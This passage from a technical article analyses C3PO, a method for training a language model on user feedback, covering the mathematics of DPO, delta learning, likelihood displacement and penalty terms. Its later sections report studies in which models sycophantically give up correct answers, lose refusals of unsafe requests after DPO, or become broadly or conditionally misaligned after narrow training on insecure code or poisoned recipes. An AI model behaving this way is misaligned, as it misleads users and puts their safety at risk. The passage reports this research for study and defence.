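When $\beta = 1$, the two factors of $\pi^-$ cancel and the optimum is exactly $\pi^+$. The trained model then immediately gives the answer it would have given after revising, much as in context distillation. When $\beta = 2$, the exponent is one half and the optimum is a compromise between old and new behaviour, the geometric mean of the two policies rescaled to sum to one. When $\beta$ is below 1, the exponent is greater than 1 and the optimum goes beyond $\pi^+$, exaggerating the differences between revised and original answers. C3PO uses $\beta = 0.1$, so it raises the ratio to the tenth power.

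Stephan and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 possible actions in place of answers. The two policies were bell curves of the same width, with $\pi^+$ centred on action 70 and $\pi^-$ on action 40. From 100 million pairs, they fitted a reward for each action by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted rewards matched the log ratio, and setting $\beta = 1$ recovered $\pi^+$. For these curves, the formula puts the peak of the optimal policy at $40 + 30/\beta$, which is action 55 for $\beta = 2$, action 70 for $\beta = 1$ and action 100, the end of the range, for $\beta = 0.5$. For $\beta = 0.1$ the peak would be at 340, far outside the range, so most of the probability would fall on the last few actions.

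The simulation confirms the algebra under ideal conditions, with a million pairs for every action. C3PO has one pair per prompt and an enormous number of possible answers. The derivation also assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, but C3PO's model is given the original answer to revise. For example, a queue class that stores its items in a list will probably still do so after revision. This dependence should help in practice because it keeps many incidental differences out of the pairs, but it makes the formula only an approximation for C3PO.

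### An invented example with three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a Python question: code with an explanation, clean code on its own, and code so stripped down that it no longer works. The user has asked for code without explanations. The probabilities in the second and third columns below are invented, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

| Answer | Original model, $\pi^-$ | Revisions, $\pi^+$ (also the optimum for $\beta = 1$) | Ratio | Optimum, $\beta = 2$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
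|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with explanation | 79.99% | 29.5% | 0.37 | 56.4% | 3.9% | Almost 0% |
| Clean code only | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 43.5% | 87.2% | Almost 0% |
| Unusable code | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50 | 0.08% | 8.9% | Almost 100% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model would follow the feedback better than the revisions do, giving clean code 87.2% of the time instead of 70%. But unusable code would also become much more common. Only one in 200 revisions is unusable, but that is 50 times the rate among the original answers, so unusable code gets the highest reward of the three kinds of answer. Below about $\beta = 0.35$, it becomes the most probable answer, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of clean code is about six in a billion.

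C3PO's training stops far short of this optimum. The model trains for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on at most 768 in-scope pairs for each piece of feedback. With the invented probabilities, only about four of those pairs would contain an unusable revision.

The early updates also differ from the final result. If the model stored one adjustable score per answer, the first DPO update would change each score in proportion to the difference between $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, not their ratio. The difference is 0.5 for clean code and 0.0049 for unusable code, so the push towards clean code is about 100 times as strong. This push weakens as the implicit reward for clean code nears its final value, while the score for unusable code keeps rising slowly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a general rule that a DPO step makes an answer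 more likely when its true chance of winning is higher than the current model implies.

Stephan and colleagues chose their training settings by experiment, using ten pieces of feedback. With learning rates below $10^{-5}$, the model never followed the feedback well enough, even after several epochs. They settled on $5 \times 10^{-5}$. At that rate, further epochs made little difference, except that the model sometimes applied the feedback to more prompts where it did not belong. Raising $\beta$ to 0.15 or 0.25 made the model follow the feedback less. Lowering it to 0.05 did the same and also increased overgeneralisation. This does not follow from the formula alone, unless exaggerating the difference between the original and revised answers had begun to spoil the model's answers. They do not investigate the cause.

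### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The formula also covers cases where the reference model is neither of the two sources. The same steps then lead to

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Only the ratio between the two sources matters here, so in principle both can be worse than the model being trained. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that training on answers from such sources often works in practice. They hypothesise that in some natural preference pairs, the better answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so imitating it would not help, but preference training on the pairs still improves the model beyond the level of that answer.

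Their simplest test counts the sections with bold headings in a model's answers. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer prompts that asked for such sections, with the exact number set for each answer. Then they trained the same model on 16,384 examples, either with supervised fine-tuning on one set of answers or with DPO on pairs. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 sections on average.

| Training | Better answer | Worse answer | Average sections after training |
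|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 sections | None | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 sections | None | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 sections | None | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections reduced its section count, because it usually writes more than three. Training it to prefer three sections to two raised the count to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. This increase was not a general effect of DPO, since reversing the pairs lowered the count and removing the difference in sections left it almost unchanged (last two rows).

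The model had learned to add more sections, and it added far too many. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the number of sections rose from 5 to 89 because the model put almost every word in bold as a separate heading. The answer scored very well on the experiment's measure but was nearly unreadable.

The size of the jump probably depends on the training settings. Geng and colleagues tried values of 5 and 10 for $\beta$, but their version of DPO divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length in tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to 0.01 in the ordinary loss, which restrains the model less than C3PO's 0.1.

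Their larger experiment used the same idea to train a general-purpose assistant, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Its developers' own preference data relied on answers from much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. Training on these data raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the developers' data. The 0.4-point difference means little, since both teams picked the best of several runs, but the small models' data were clearly competitive.

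The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 57.5 on average, about the same as the model being trained, but it was much better at mathematics, so some of the gain could have come from its stronger answers. Other results are harder to explain that way. When the better answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which averaged only 45.8, the trained model still improved to 59.3. With pairs from two small Llama models, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, though the better of the two Llamas scored only 75.7%.

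Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. Training moves the student's weights towards the better teacher's and away from the other's. The difference between the teachers' weights points partly in the right direction even if both teachers are worse than the student, but it also contains their errors, which build up with longer training. In one case, the student starts at 80% accuracy and the teachers are at 70% and 60%. If there are very many inputs and the errors are unrelated, the student can reach at most about 80.2% according to the paper's equations. With unlimited training, its accuracy would fall to about 57%, below both teachers.

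These results suggest that training on pairs with C3PO could produce a model that follows feedback more consistently than the revisions it learned from, which follow it only as well as the original model could manage. They also suggest that the trained model could overdo the change. A user who asks for slightly shorter emails wants a particular amount of shortening, but the pairs show only that shorter is better, so the model might reply to everything in one line.

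### Unintended differences between the two sources

The ratio $\pi^+/\pi^-$ includes every difference between revisions and original answers, whether or not the user asked for it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, in a study of models that answer a factual question correctly but give up the answer when the user objects. The rate of this fault in the open model OLMo-3-7B rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. About half the preference data came from a delta-learning recipe in which Qwen3-32B wrote all the better answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the worse ones. The larger Qwen had the fault 22.5 times as often as the smaller.

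Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced the fault at a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. This is roughly what we would expect from the derivation, in which the log ratio is the reward. Yet Blank and colleagues found no examples of the fault in the training data. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations of more than one turn, and in the few where a user corrected a fact, both answers complied and differed only in quality. Filtering out suspicious examples solved the problem only when it removed much of the dataset.

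Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why one fixed pair of sources is especially risky. Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. If the better source uses it with probability $p^+$ and the worse source with probability $p^-$, someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the better answer with accuracy

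$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p^+ - p^-\rvert.$$

Adding more data from the same two sources does not reduce this. With many sources, a given feature appears sometimes in the better answer and sometimes in the worse one, so it is a less reliable shortcut.

Their experiments are less favourable to delta learning than those of Geng and colleagues. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the same prompts with different answers. Its average score rose by 4.8 points with data from many models and a judge, but fell by 0.14 points on average with data from single pairs of models. Six other models followed a similar pattern. The method is nevertheless used in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using it after imitating a stronger model's answers had stopped helping. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on the same kind of data at first made a model less accurate, and that turning off two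 mechanisms specific to its architecture solved the problem.

In C3PO, one feature is supposed to predict which answer in a pair is the revision, and every other feature should be uninformative. In the invented example, 29.5% of revisions and 79.99% of original answers contain an explanation, so someone who checked only for an explanation would identify the revision in about 75% of pairs. Revising the original answer helps keep other features uninformative, because anything the model copies from it appears in both answers. But if the model tended to sound more deferential whenever it revised, DPO would reinforce that too. Stephan and colleagues measured only how well answers followed the feedback, so their scores would not show such a side effect.

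### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of the better answers while the loss improves. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may not appear in the data. In a theoretical case from the invented example, with $\beta = 0.1$, clean code and code with an explanation both lose nearly all their probability to unusable code.

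*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers falls on test data as well as training data. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO on pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The trained model scored 57.26% or 57.09% when the rejected answer was wrong, and 56.72% or 56.63% when it was right. Whether the preferred answer was right made even less difference. These gaps are small, but they fit the idea that DPO works more by pushing the model away from rejected answers than by pulling it towards preferred ones.

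Razin and colleagues studied displacement in its simplest form by training models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, and each possible next token also has a vector. The more closely the two align, the higher the token's score. Training on this pair moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Since both words express disagreement, the subtraction largely cancels their shared meaning, and what remains can align with an unrelated or opposite word.

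Longer answers also depend on the model's internal representations of the text. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar two answers are to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each token of the better answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the worse answer. In tests, pairs with higher scores led to larger falls in the better answer's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these falls.

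This can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests by training it on pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the better answers also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did.

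This finding complicates the case for minimal contrast but doesn't refute it. Revisions share much of their text with the originals, but shared text did not predict displacement in these tests. The more obvious risk for C3PO is pairs where the revision failed to change the relevant behaviour, such as two emails without emojis, since these resemble the pairs of refusals. Feedback that asks for shorter answers may carry an extra risk. Razin and colleagues noticed that the worse answer in high-scoring pairs was often the longer one, and this would usually be true when the user wants code without explanations.

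Displacement can also limit the benefits of delta learning. Geng and colleagues found that larger differences in quality between the two answers generally led to better results, up to about half a point on a five-point scale. But training their 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made it worse, and both answers became less likely. They suspect this happened because even the worse answers were much better than the model's own, so the model was moving away from good behaviour.

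### Anchored objectives

APO-zero, which pushes the better answer's probability up and the worse one's down, belongs to a family of objectives called anchored preference optimisation (APO). They specify what should happen to each answer's probability as well as to the gap. For data whose preferred answers are worse than the model's own, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down, which lowers both probabilities, and the worse answer's by more:

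$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)\big) - \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

The first term gets smaller as the better answer becomes less probable, and the second as the gap widens.

Choosing the wrong version can lower a model's score. On the CLAIR revisions, APO-zero raised the June benchmark score by an average of 2.93 points over all 18 checkpoints, while APO-down lowered it by 5.22 points and DPO by 1.68. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the implicit rewards of 100 held-out pairs. At first DPO behaved like APO-zero, with high rewards for both answers, but for the rest of training it was closer to APO-down. This may be another reason for C3PO to train briefly.

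Training can narrow the gap between the two answers and still leave the worse one more likely. If a model is initially 1,000 times as likely to write the original answer as the revision, and training improves the revision's relative odds by a factor of 100, the original is still ten times as likely. In the CLAIR experiments, the worse answers were still more likely than the revisions at the end of training, even though the implicit rewards favoured the revisions.

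C3PO's revisions are supposed to be better than the model's usual answers by the user's own standard, so APO-zero seems the natural choice. Stephan and colleagues used plain DPO and did not compare it with anchored objectives. Their supervised terms apply to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so they do not directly keep the revisions probable. Anchoring would address that weakness, but it would not remove unwanted differences between the paired answers. When Blank and colleagues trained with APO-zero and APO-down, the model became at least as prone to abandoning correct answers as it did with DPO.

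## How training limits changes where the feedback does not apply

C3PO's revision pairs alone don't show the model where the feedback stops applying, so the loss includes a further term for each set of prompts where the model should keep its old behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{near}}).$$

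The DPO loss applies to the revision pairs, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$. The other two terms, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are supervised losses on the original model's answers to the out-of-scope prompts ($\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$) and the near-scope prompts ($\mathcal{D}_{\text{near}}$).

Stephan and colleagues chose the weights by a grid search and found that both had to be above zero. The exact value of $\lambda_1$ mattered little, and they settled on 0.2. Raising the near-scope weight, $\lambda_2$, above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback far less on in-scope prompts and reduced overgeneralisation only slightly. They don't state a final value for $\lambda_2$, but 0.1 seems likely. Training with the DPO loss alone more than tripled their measure of behaviour change outside the feedback's scope.

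The near-scope weight is harder to set, plausibly because near-scope prompts are more similar to in-scope ones. An update that preserves the explanation in the answer to a C++ question will tend to restore it for Python questions too. A request to explain relativity has little in common with a Python question, so preserving the old answer to it hardly interferes with the new behaviour. A high $\lambda_2$ also increases the harm when GPT-4 puts an in-scope prompt in the near-scope set by mistake.

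### Supervised fine-tuning as a penalty on change

Supervised fine-tuning normally teaches a model something new. Here the model wrote the answers itself, so the loss mainly discourages change. For a single prompt, averaging over answers from the original model $\pi_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of } \pi_0} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]}_{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}.$$

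The entropy measures how varied the original model's answers are, and training cannot affect it. Minimising the supervised loss therefore means minimising the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one.

That divergence and its slope are both zero when training starts. On average, the supervised terms therefore have no effect until the DPO term has changed the model, and they resist small changes only weakly. Suppose the original model explains its code in 80% of its answers to a C++ question. If the trained model does so in 79%, the divergence is 0.0003. At 70% it is 0.026, and at 10% it is 1.36. Training will therefore probably change the model's behaviour on C++ questions slightly if that makes the DPO loss easier to reduce.

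### Direction and location

The KL penalty in RLHF, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over answers generated by the trained model and applies to the same prompts as the reward. C3PO implicitly applies this penalty to in-scope prompts, because its DPO term optimises the same objective as RLHF. Its supervised terms apply to other prompts and use the opposite KL direction, which averages over the reference model's answers.

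One practical advantage of C3PO's direction of the divergence is that the original model can generate all the answers before training begins, because it doesn't change. Estimating the divergence in the RLHF direction requires new answers from the trained model as it changes.

The direction of the divergence also affects which changes the penalty discourages most. As an example of mild overgeneralisation, suppose the original model answers a C++ question with code alone once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained model does so 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.10 in C3PO's direction and 0.60 in RLHF's. If the rate instead falls from 10% to once in 10,000, the two numbers swap. C3PO's penalty is therefore better at preventing the loss of an old behaviour than the occasional appearance of a new one. It still grows large if the new behaviour largely replaces the old one, because the old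 answers then become improbable.

Overgeneralisation depends more on where the model's behaviour changes than on the direction of the change. The table compares two invented outcomes of training on the Python feedback, using the RLHF direction for Python questions and C3PO's direction for C++ questions.

| Model | Explains its code for Python | Explains its code for C++ | Divergence on Python questions | Divergence on C++ questions |
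|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the feedback | 10% | 80% | 1.15 | 0 |
| Overgeneralises | 10% | 10% | 1.15 | 1.36 |

The last two models behave identically on Python questions, so they get the same reward and the same in-scope penalty. An objective that covers only those prompts scores them equally, however large its KL coefficient, so it needs a term for C++ questions to tell them apart.

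A penalty on in-scope prompts can still protect other behaviour indirectly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many settings for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then tested how much the model had forgotten on unrelated benchmarks. Divergence from the original model on the new task's prompts explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition task, where they could train to convergence, divergence explained 96% when measured in C3PO's direction and 93% in RLHF's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation.

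These results concern general abilities, which C3PO's out-of-scope prompts are meant to protect. They are weaker evidence that an in-scope penalty would stop the model from applying feedback about Python to C++. Because the user has asked for a change, reducing the in-scope divergence can also mean following the feedback less.

There are usually many ways to follow the feedback, though, and some are closer to the original model than others. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model forgets less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning because it trains on its own answers, which leads it towards a nearby solution. When they worked out the closest solution in the image task and used it for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

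This counts in favour of revisions, since a model's rewrite of its own answer is probably closer to its usual behaviour than another model's answer. But C3PO's data stay fixed during training. In a test on science questions, two methods that trained on fixed data from outside sources moved the model further from its original behaviour than two that trained on its own current answers. One of the fixed-data methods also trained on rejected answers, as DPO does, but this did not help.

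### Sampled answers or full probabilities

Stephan and colleagues also tried replacing the supervised terms with knowledge distillation. A sampled answer contains one token at each position for the model to imitate. Distillation uses the original model's probabilities for every possible token at that position, and the loss is the average over positions $t$ of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

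where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the original answer before position $t$. Models trained this way followed the feedback substantially less on in-scope prompts. Stephan and colleagues describe distillation as a stronger constraint and suggest that it may help to allow subtle changes in the model's probabilities outside the feedback's scope.

The result is puzzling because the two losses should agree on average. If the answers are exact samples from the original model, summing the divergences over positions and averaging over answers gives $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ for whole answers. The supervised loss differs from this only by a constant, the entropy of $\pi_0$, so the expected gradients are identical when the losses have the same scale. The difference in results must therefore come from finite samples, the way the answers were sampled, or the weighting.

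With finite samples, the supervised loss is a noisier version of the distillation loss. A token with a probability of 1% appears in about one of every 100 samples at a given position, but the distillation loss always includes it. C3PO makes a single pass over at most 768 answers in each set, so the supervised terms may restrain the model less consistently than distillation does.

The sampling method could matter more. Stephan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely, and with a top-p value of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 70%. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 65% and 35%. If the temperature is applied first, as is usual, it raises the more likely token to about 71%, and top-p sampling then removes the other. The supervised loss would train the model to choose the first token every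 time, while distillation would preserve the original probabilities. With such samples, the supervised terms no longer have a slope of zero at the start. They push the model towards more predictable answers, which may leave it freer to change on in-scope prompts than matching every probability would.

Weighting is harder to assess. Stephan and colleagues do not report a separate search for the best distillation weights, so a lower weight might have worked better. But they averaged the distillation loss over positions, while the supervised loss in their paper sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer. If their code also used this sum, distillation at equal weights would have been the weaker penalty, and weighting alone would not explain the result. Repeating the comparison with unmodified samples and several weights for each loss would help separate these explanations.

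### A penalty, not a fixed limit

C3PO limits change on near-scope prompts by adding a penalty with a fixed weight to the DPO loss. A hard constraint, which the word "constrained" in its name could suggest, would instead minimise the DPO loss subject to, say, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le \varepsilon$ on those prompts. With the penalty, the model can change by any amount on near-scope prompts if the DPO loss falls by enough to make up for it, so the amount of change will vary from one piece of feedback to another, even with the same loss weights.

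Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, use an explicit limit, though on harm rather than on change. Their method needs a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harmfulness, and it solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le C.$$

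A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ combines the two models into a single reward, $r - \lambda c$. For a given $\lambda$, the method generates new preference labels from this reward and trains on them with DPO. It then estimates the average cost of the trained model's answers, raises $\lambda$ if that cost is above the limit $C$ or lowers it if the cost is below, and repeats the cycle. In C3PO, by contrast, the weights on the loss terms stay fixed regardless of how the model behaves on near-scope prompts.

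Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of zero. Ordinary DPO gave an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. With a multiplier of 1, the reward was 2.90 and the cost −9.47. A multiplier of 0.4 raised the reward to 4.26 and still met the limit, with a cost of −0.58. Beaver-v1, which enforces a similar constraint with reinforcement learning, was safer (cost −11.64) but much less helpful (reward 0.39).

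The limit applies only to the average cost. With the multiplier at 0.4, the costs had a standard deviation of 16.70, so if they are spread fairly evenly around the average, nearly half the answers would still be on the harmful side of zero. The KL term in this method remains an ordinary penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps an adjustable multiplier and adds exploration bonuses.

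The same approach could work for C3PO, with near-scope divergence in place of harm. Training would raise $\lambda_2$ whenever the divergence on a held-out set of near-scope prompts exceeded the limit. The divergence would be easy to measure. It is zero at the start of training, so with exact samples it equals the rise in the supervised loss since then. Nobody would need to find one weight that suits all feedback, although somebody would still have to choose the limit. The average divergence could also stay within the limit even if the model's responses to a few prompts changed a lot.

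### Evidence from defences against emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment independently tests these ideas. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour: the model starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question. This is a severe form of overgeneralisation, though nobody asks for the narrow behaviour as feedback.

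Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in code, law, medicine and security. A good defence should keep the model's general behaviour intact while letting it learn what is in the training data, even if that is harmful. Otherwise a company that offers fine-tuning would also block its customers' legitimate changes.

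Some of their defences change the training method:

- A KL penalty discourages changes in the model's token probabilities on the fine-tuning data themselves.
- A feature penalty discourages changes in its internal activations on the same data.
- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to move that way.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and leaves this instruction out afterwards.

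The other defences mix in ordinary questions and answers, equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data in the results below. The answers come from an existing dataset or from the original model. For the "selected" version, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals. The table shows averages over the four fields, calculated from their results. Each result comes from a single training run.

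| Defence | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary examples, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
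| Ordinary examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Original model's answers | 2.4% | 37.2% | 12.9% |

Restricting changes on the training prompts with a KL penalty can prevent side effects elsewhere, as the findings on forgetting would suggest. But the penalty also nearly halved the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach. For the legal data, no weight that Kaczér and colleagues tried prevented the side effects while keeping the narrow behaviour. With a weight of 0.03, the model still gave harmful answers to 18% of general questions. With 0.3 it almost never did, but harmful legal answers also fell from 23% to 0.6%.

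Training on the original model's own answers is the closest match to C3PO's supervised terms. It reduced harmful general answers by almost 90% without weakening the narrow behaviour, which supports C3PO's choice to put the penalty on other prompts. However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, and the extra prompts were general, with no equivalent of near-scope prompts. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on harmful medical advice, adding 5% extra data reduced harmful general answers from 35% to 11%, while adding 50% reduced them to 0.6%.

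The defences also differed in how much they interfered with harmless learning. One test taught the model arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. Mixing in ordinary examples barely changed these results, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy after training was 87.7% with the KL penalty, 38.3% with the strongest persona steering, and 91.3% with 5% ordinary examples mixed in.

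Their way of selecting examples might also improve C3PO, for which Stephan and colleagues use all near-scope prompts equally. A model trained with DPO alone overgeneralises, so comparing its near-scope answers with the original model's would show which had changed most. The prompts for those answers could then get more weight, or serve as a guide for writing similar ones.

Work on why the misalignment spreads helps explain why near-scope prompts need their own term. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions, and the shifts tended to be more similar for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. If the same holds for C3PO,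 a C++ question should be affected more than a question about relativity. Zhang and colleagues also tried various learning-rate schedules on one dataset, but none gave clearly better general behaviour for the same training loss.

### What ordinary examples can miss

Mixing in ordinary data can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The researchers then added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data. With this instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time, even when insecure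 code made up only 20% of the mixture.

Later training on harmless conversations worked better but did not remove the problem completely. After 10,000 of these conversations, a GPT-4o model that was first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the formatting instruction, about ten times the rate without it.

The harmless conversations in these experiments resemble C3PO's out-of-scope prompts. Including these conversations protected the model's behaviour on questions unlike the training data, but much less on questions that shared some features with that data. This fits Stephan and colleagues' finding that the near-scope weight also has to be above zero.

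In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used harmless data much closer to the harmful kind. They trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish included fish. The recipes without fish were similar to near-scope prompts because they differed from the harmful ones in only one respect. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

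The harmless recipes taught the model that dishes without fish should be safe, but the data included nothing about fish outside recipes. The emoji feedback could leave a similar gap. If all the near-scope prompts are emails to other people, the model can learn from them that the recipient matters, but not that the feedback covers only emails. It might then drop emojis from a birthday card for the boss. To prevent this, the near-scope prompts would also have to include other kinds of message to the boss.

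## How well C3PO works, and how it compares with prompting

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback, each of which applies only in some contexts. They wrote half of them, and GPT-4 generated the other half from templates that asked for things a language model would not already do well. One of their own is "Always use some heart or kiss emoji when texting my girlfriend Maddie", and one of GPT-4's asks for alliteration in suggested brand names. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for each piece and compared its answers with the original model's on a held-out fifth of the prompts, which included 192 in-scope, 192 near-scope and 192 out-of-scope prompts.

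### How the scores work

For 14 of the human-written pieces of feedback, such as those about length or the use of a particular word, simple rules can determine whether an answer complies. The score $s(x)$ for a prompt is 1 if only the trained model's answer follows the feedback, −1 if only the original model's does, and 0 if both or neither do. For the other 86 pieces, GPT-4 compared the two answers on a five-point scale, which Stephan and colleagues converted to a range from −1 to 1. The trained model's answer gets 0.5 if it follows the feedback better than the original model's, and 1 if it follows it much better.

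Three numbers summarise the results:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{in scope}} s(x), \qquad S_{\text{out}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{not in scope}} |s(x)|, \qquad S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{S_{\text{in}} + (1 - S_{\text{out}})}{2}.$$

$S_{\text{in}}$ measures in-scope adherence, and $S_{\text{out}}$ measures change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. Both are averages over the 100 pieces of feedback. $S_{\text{out}}$ uses the absolute value of the change, so a change in either direction counts against the method. With the emoji feedback, for example, an email to a friend raises $S_{\text{out}}$ if it gains or loses emojis.

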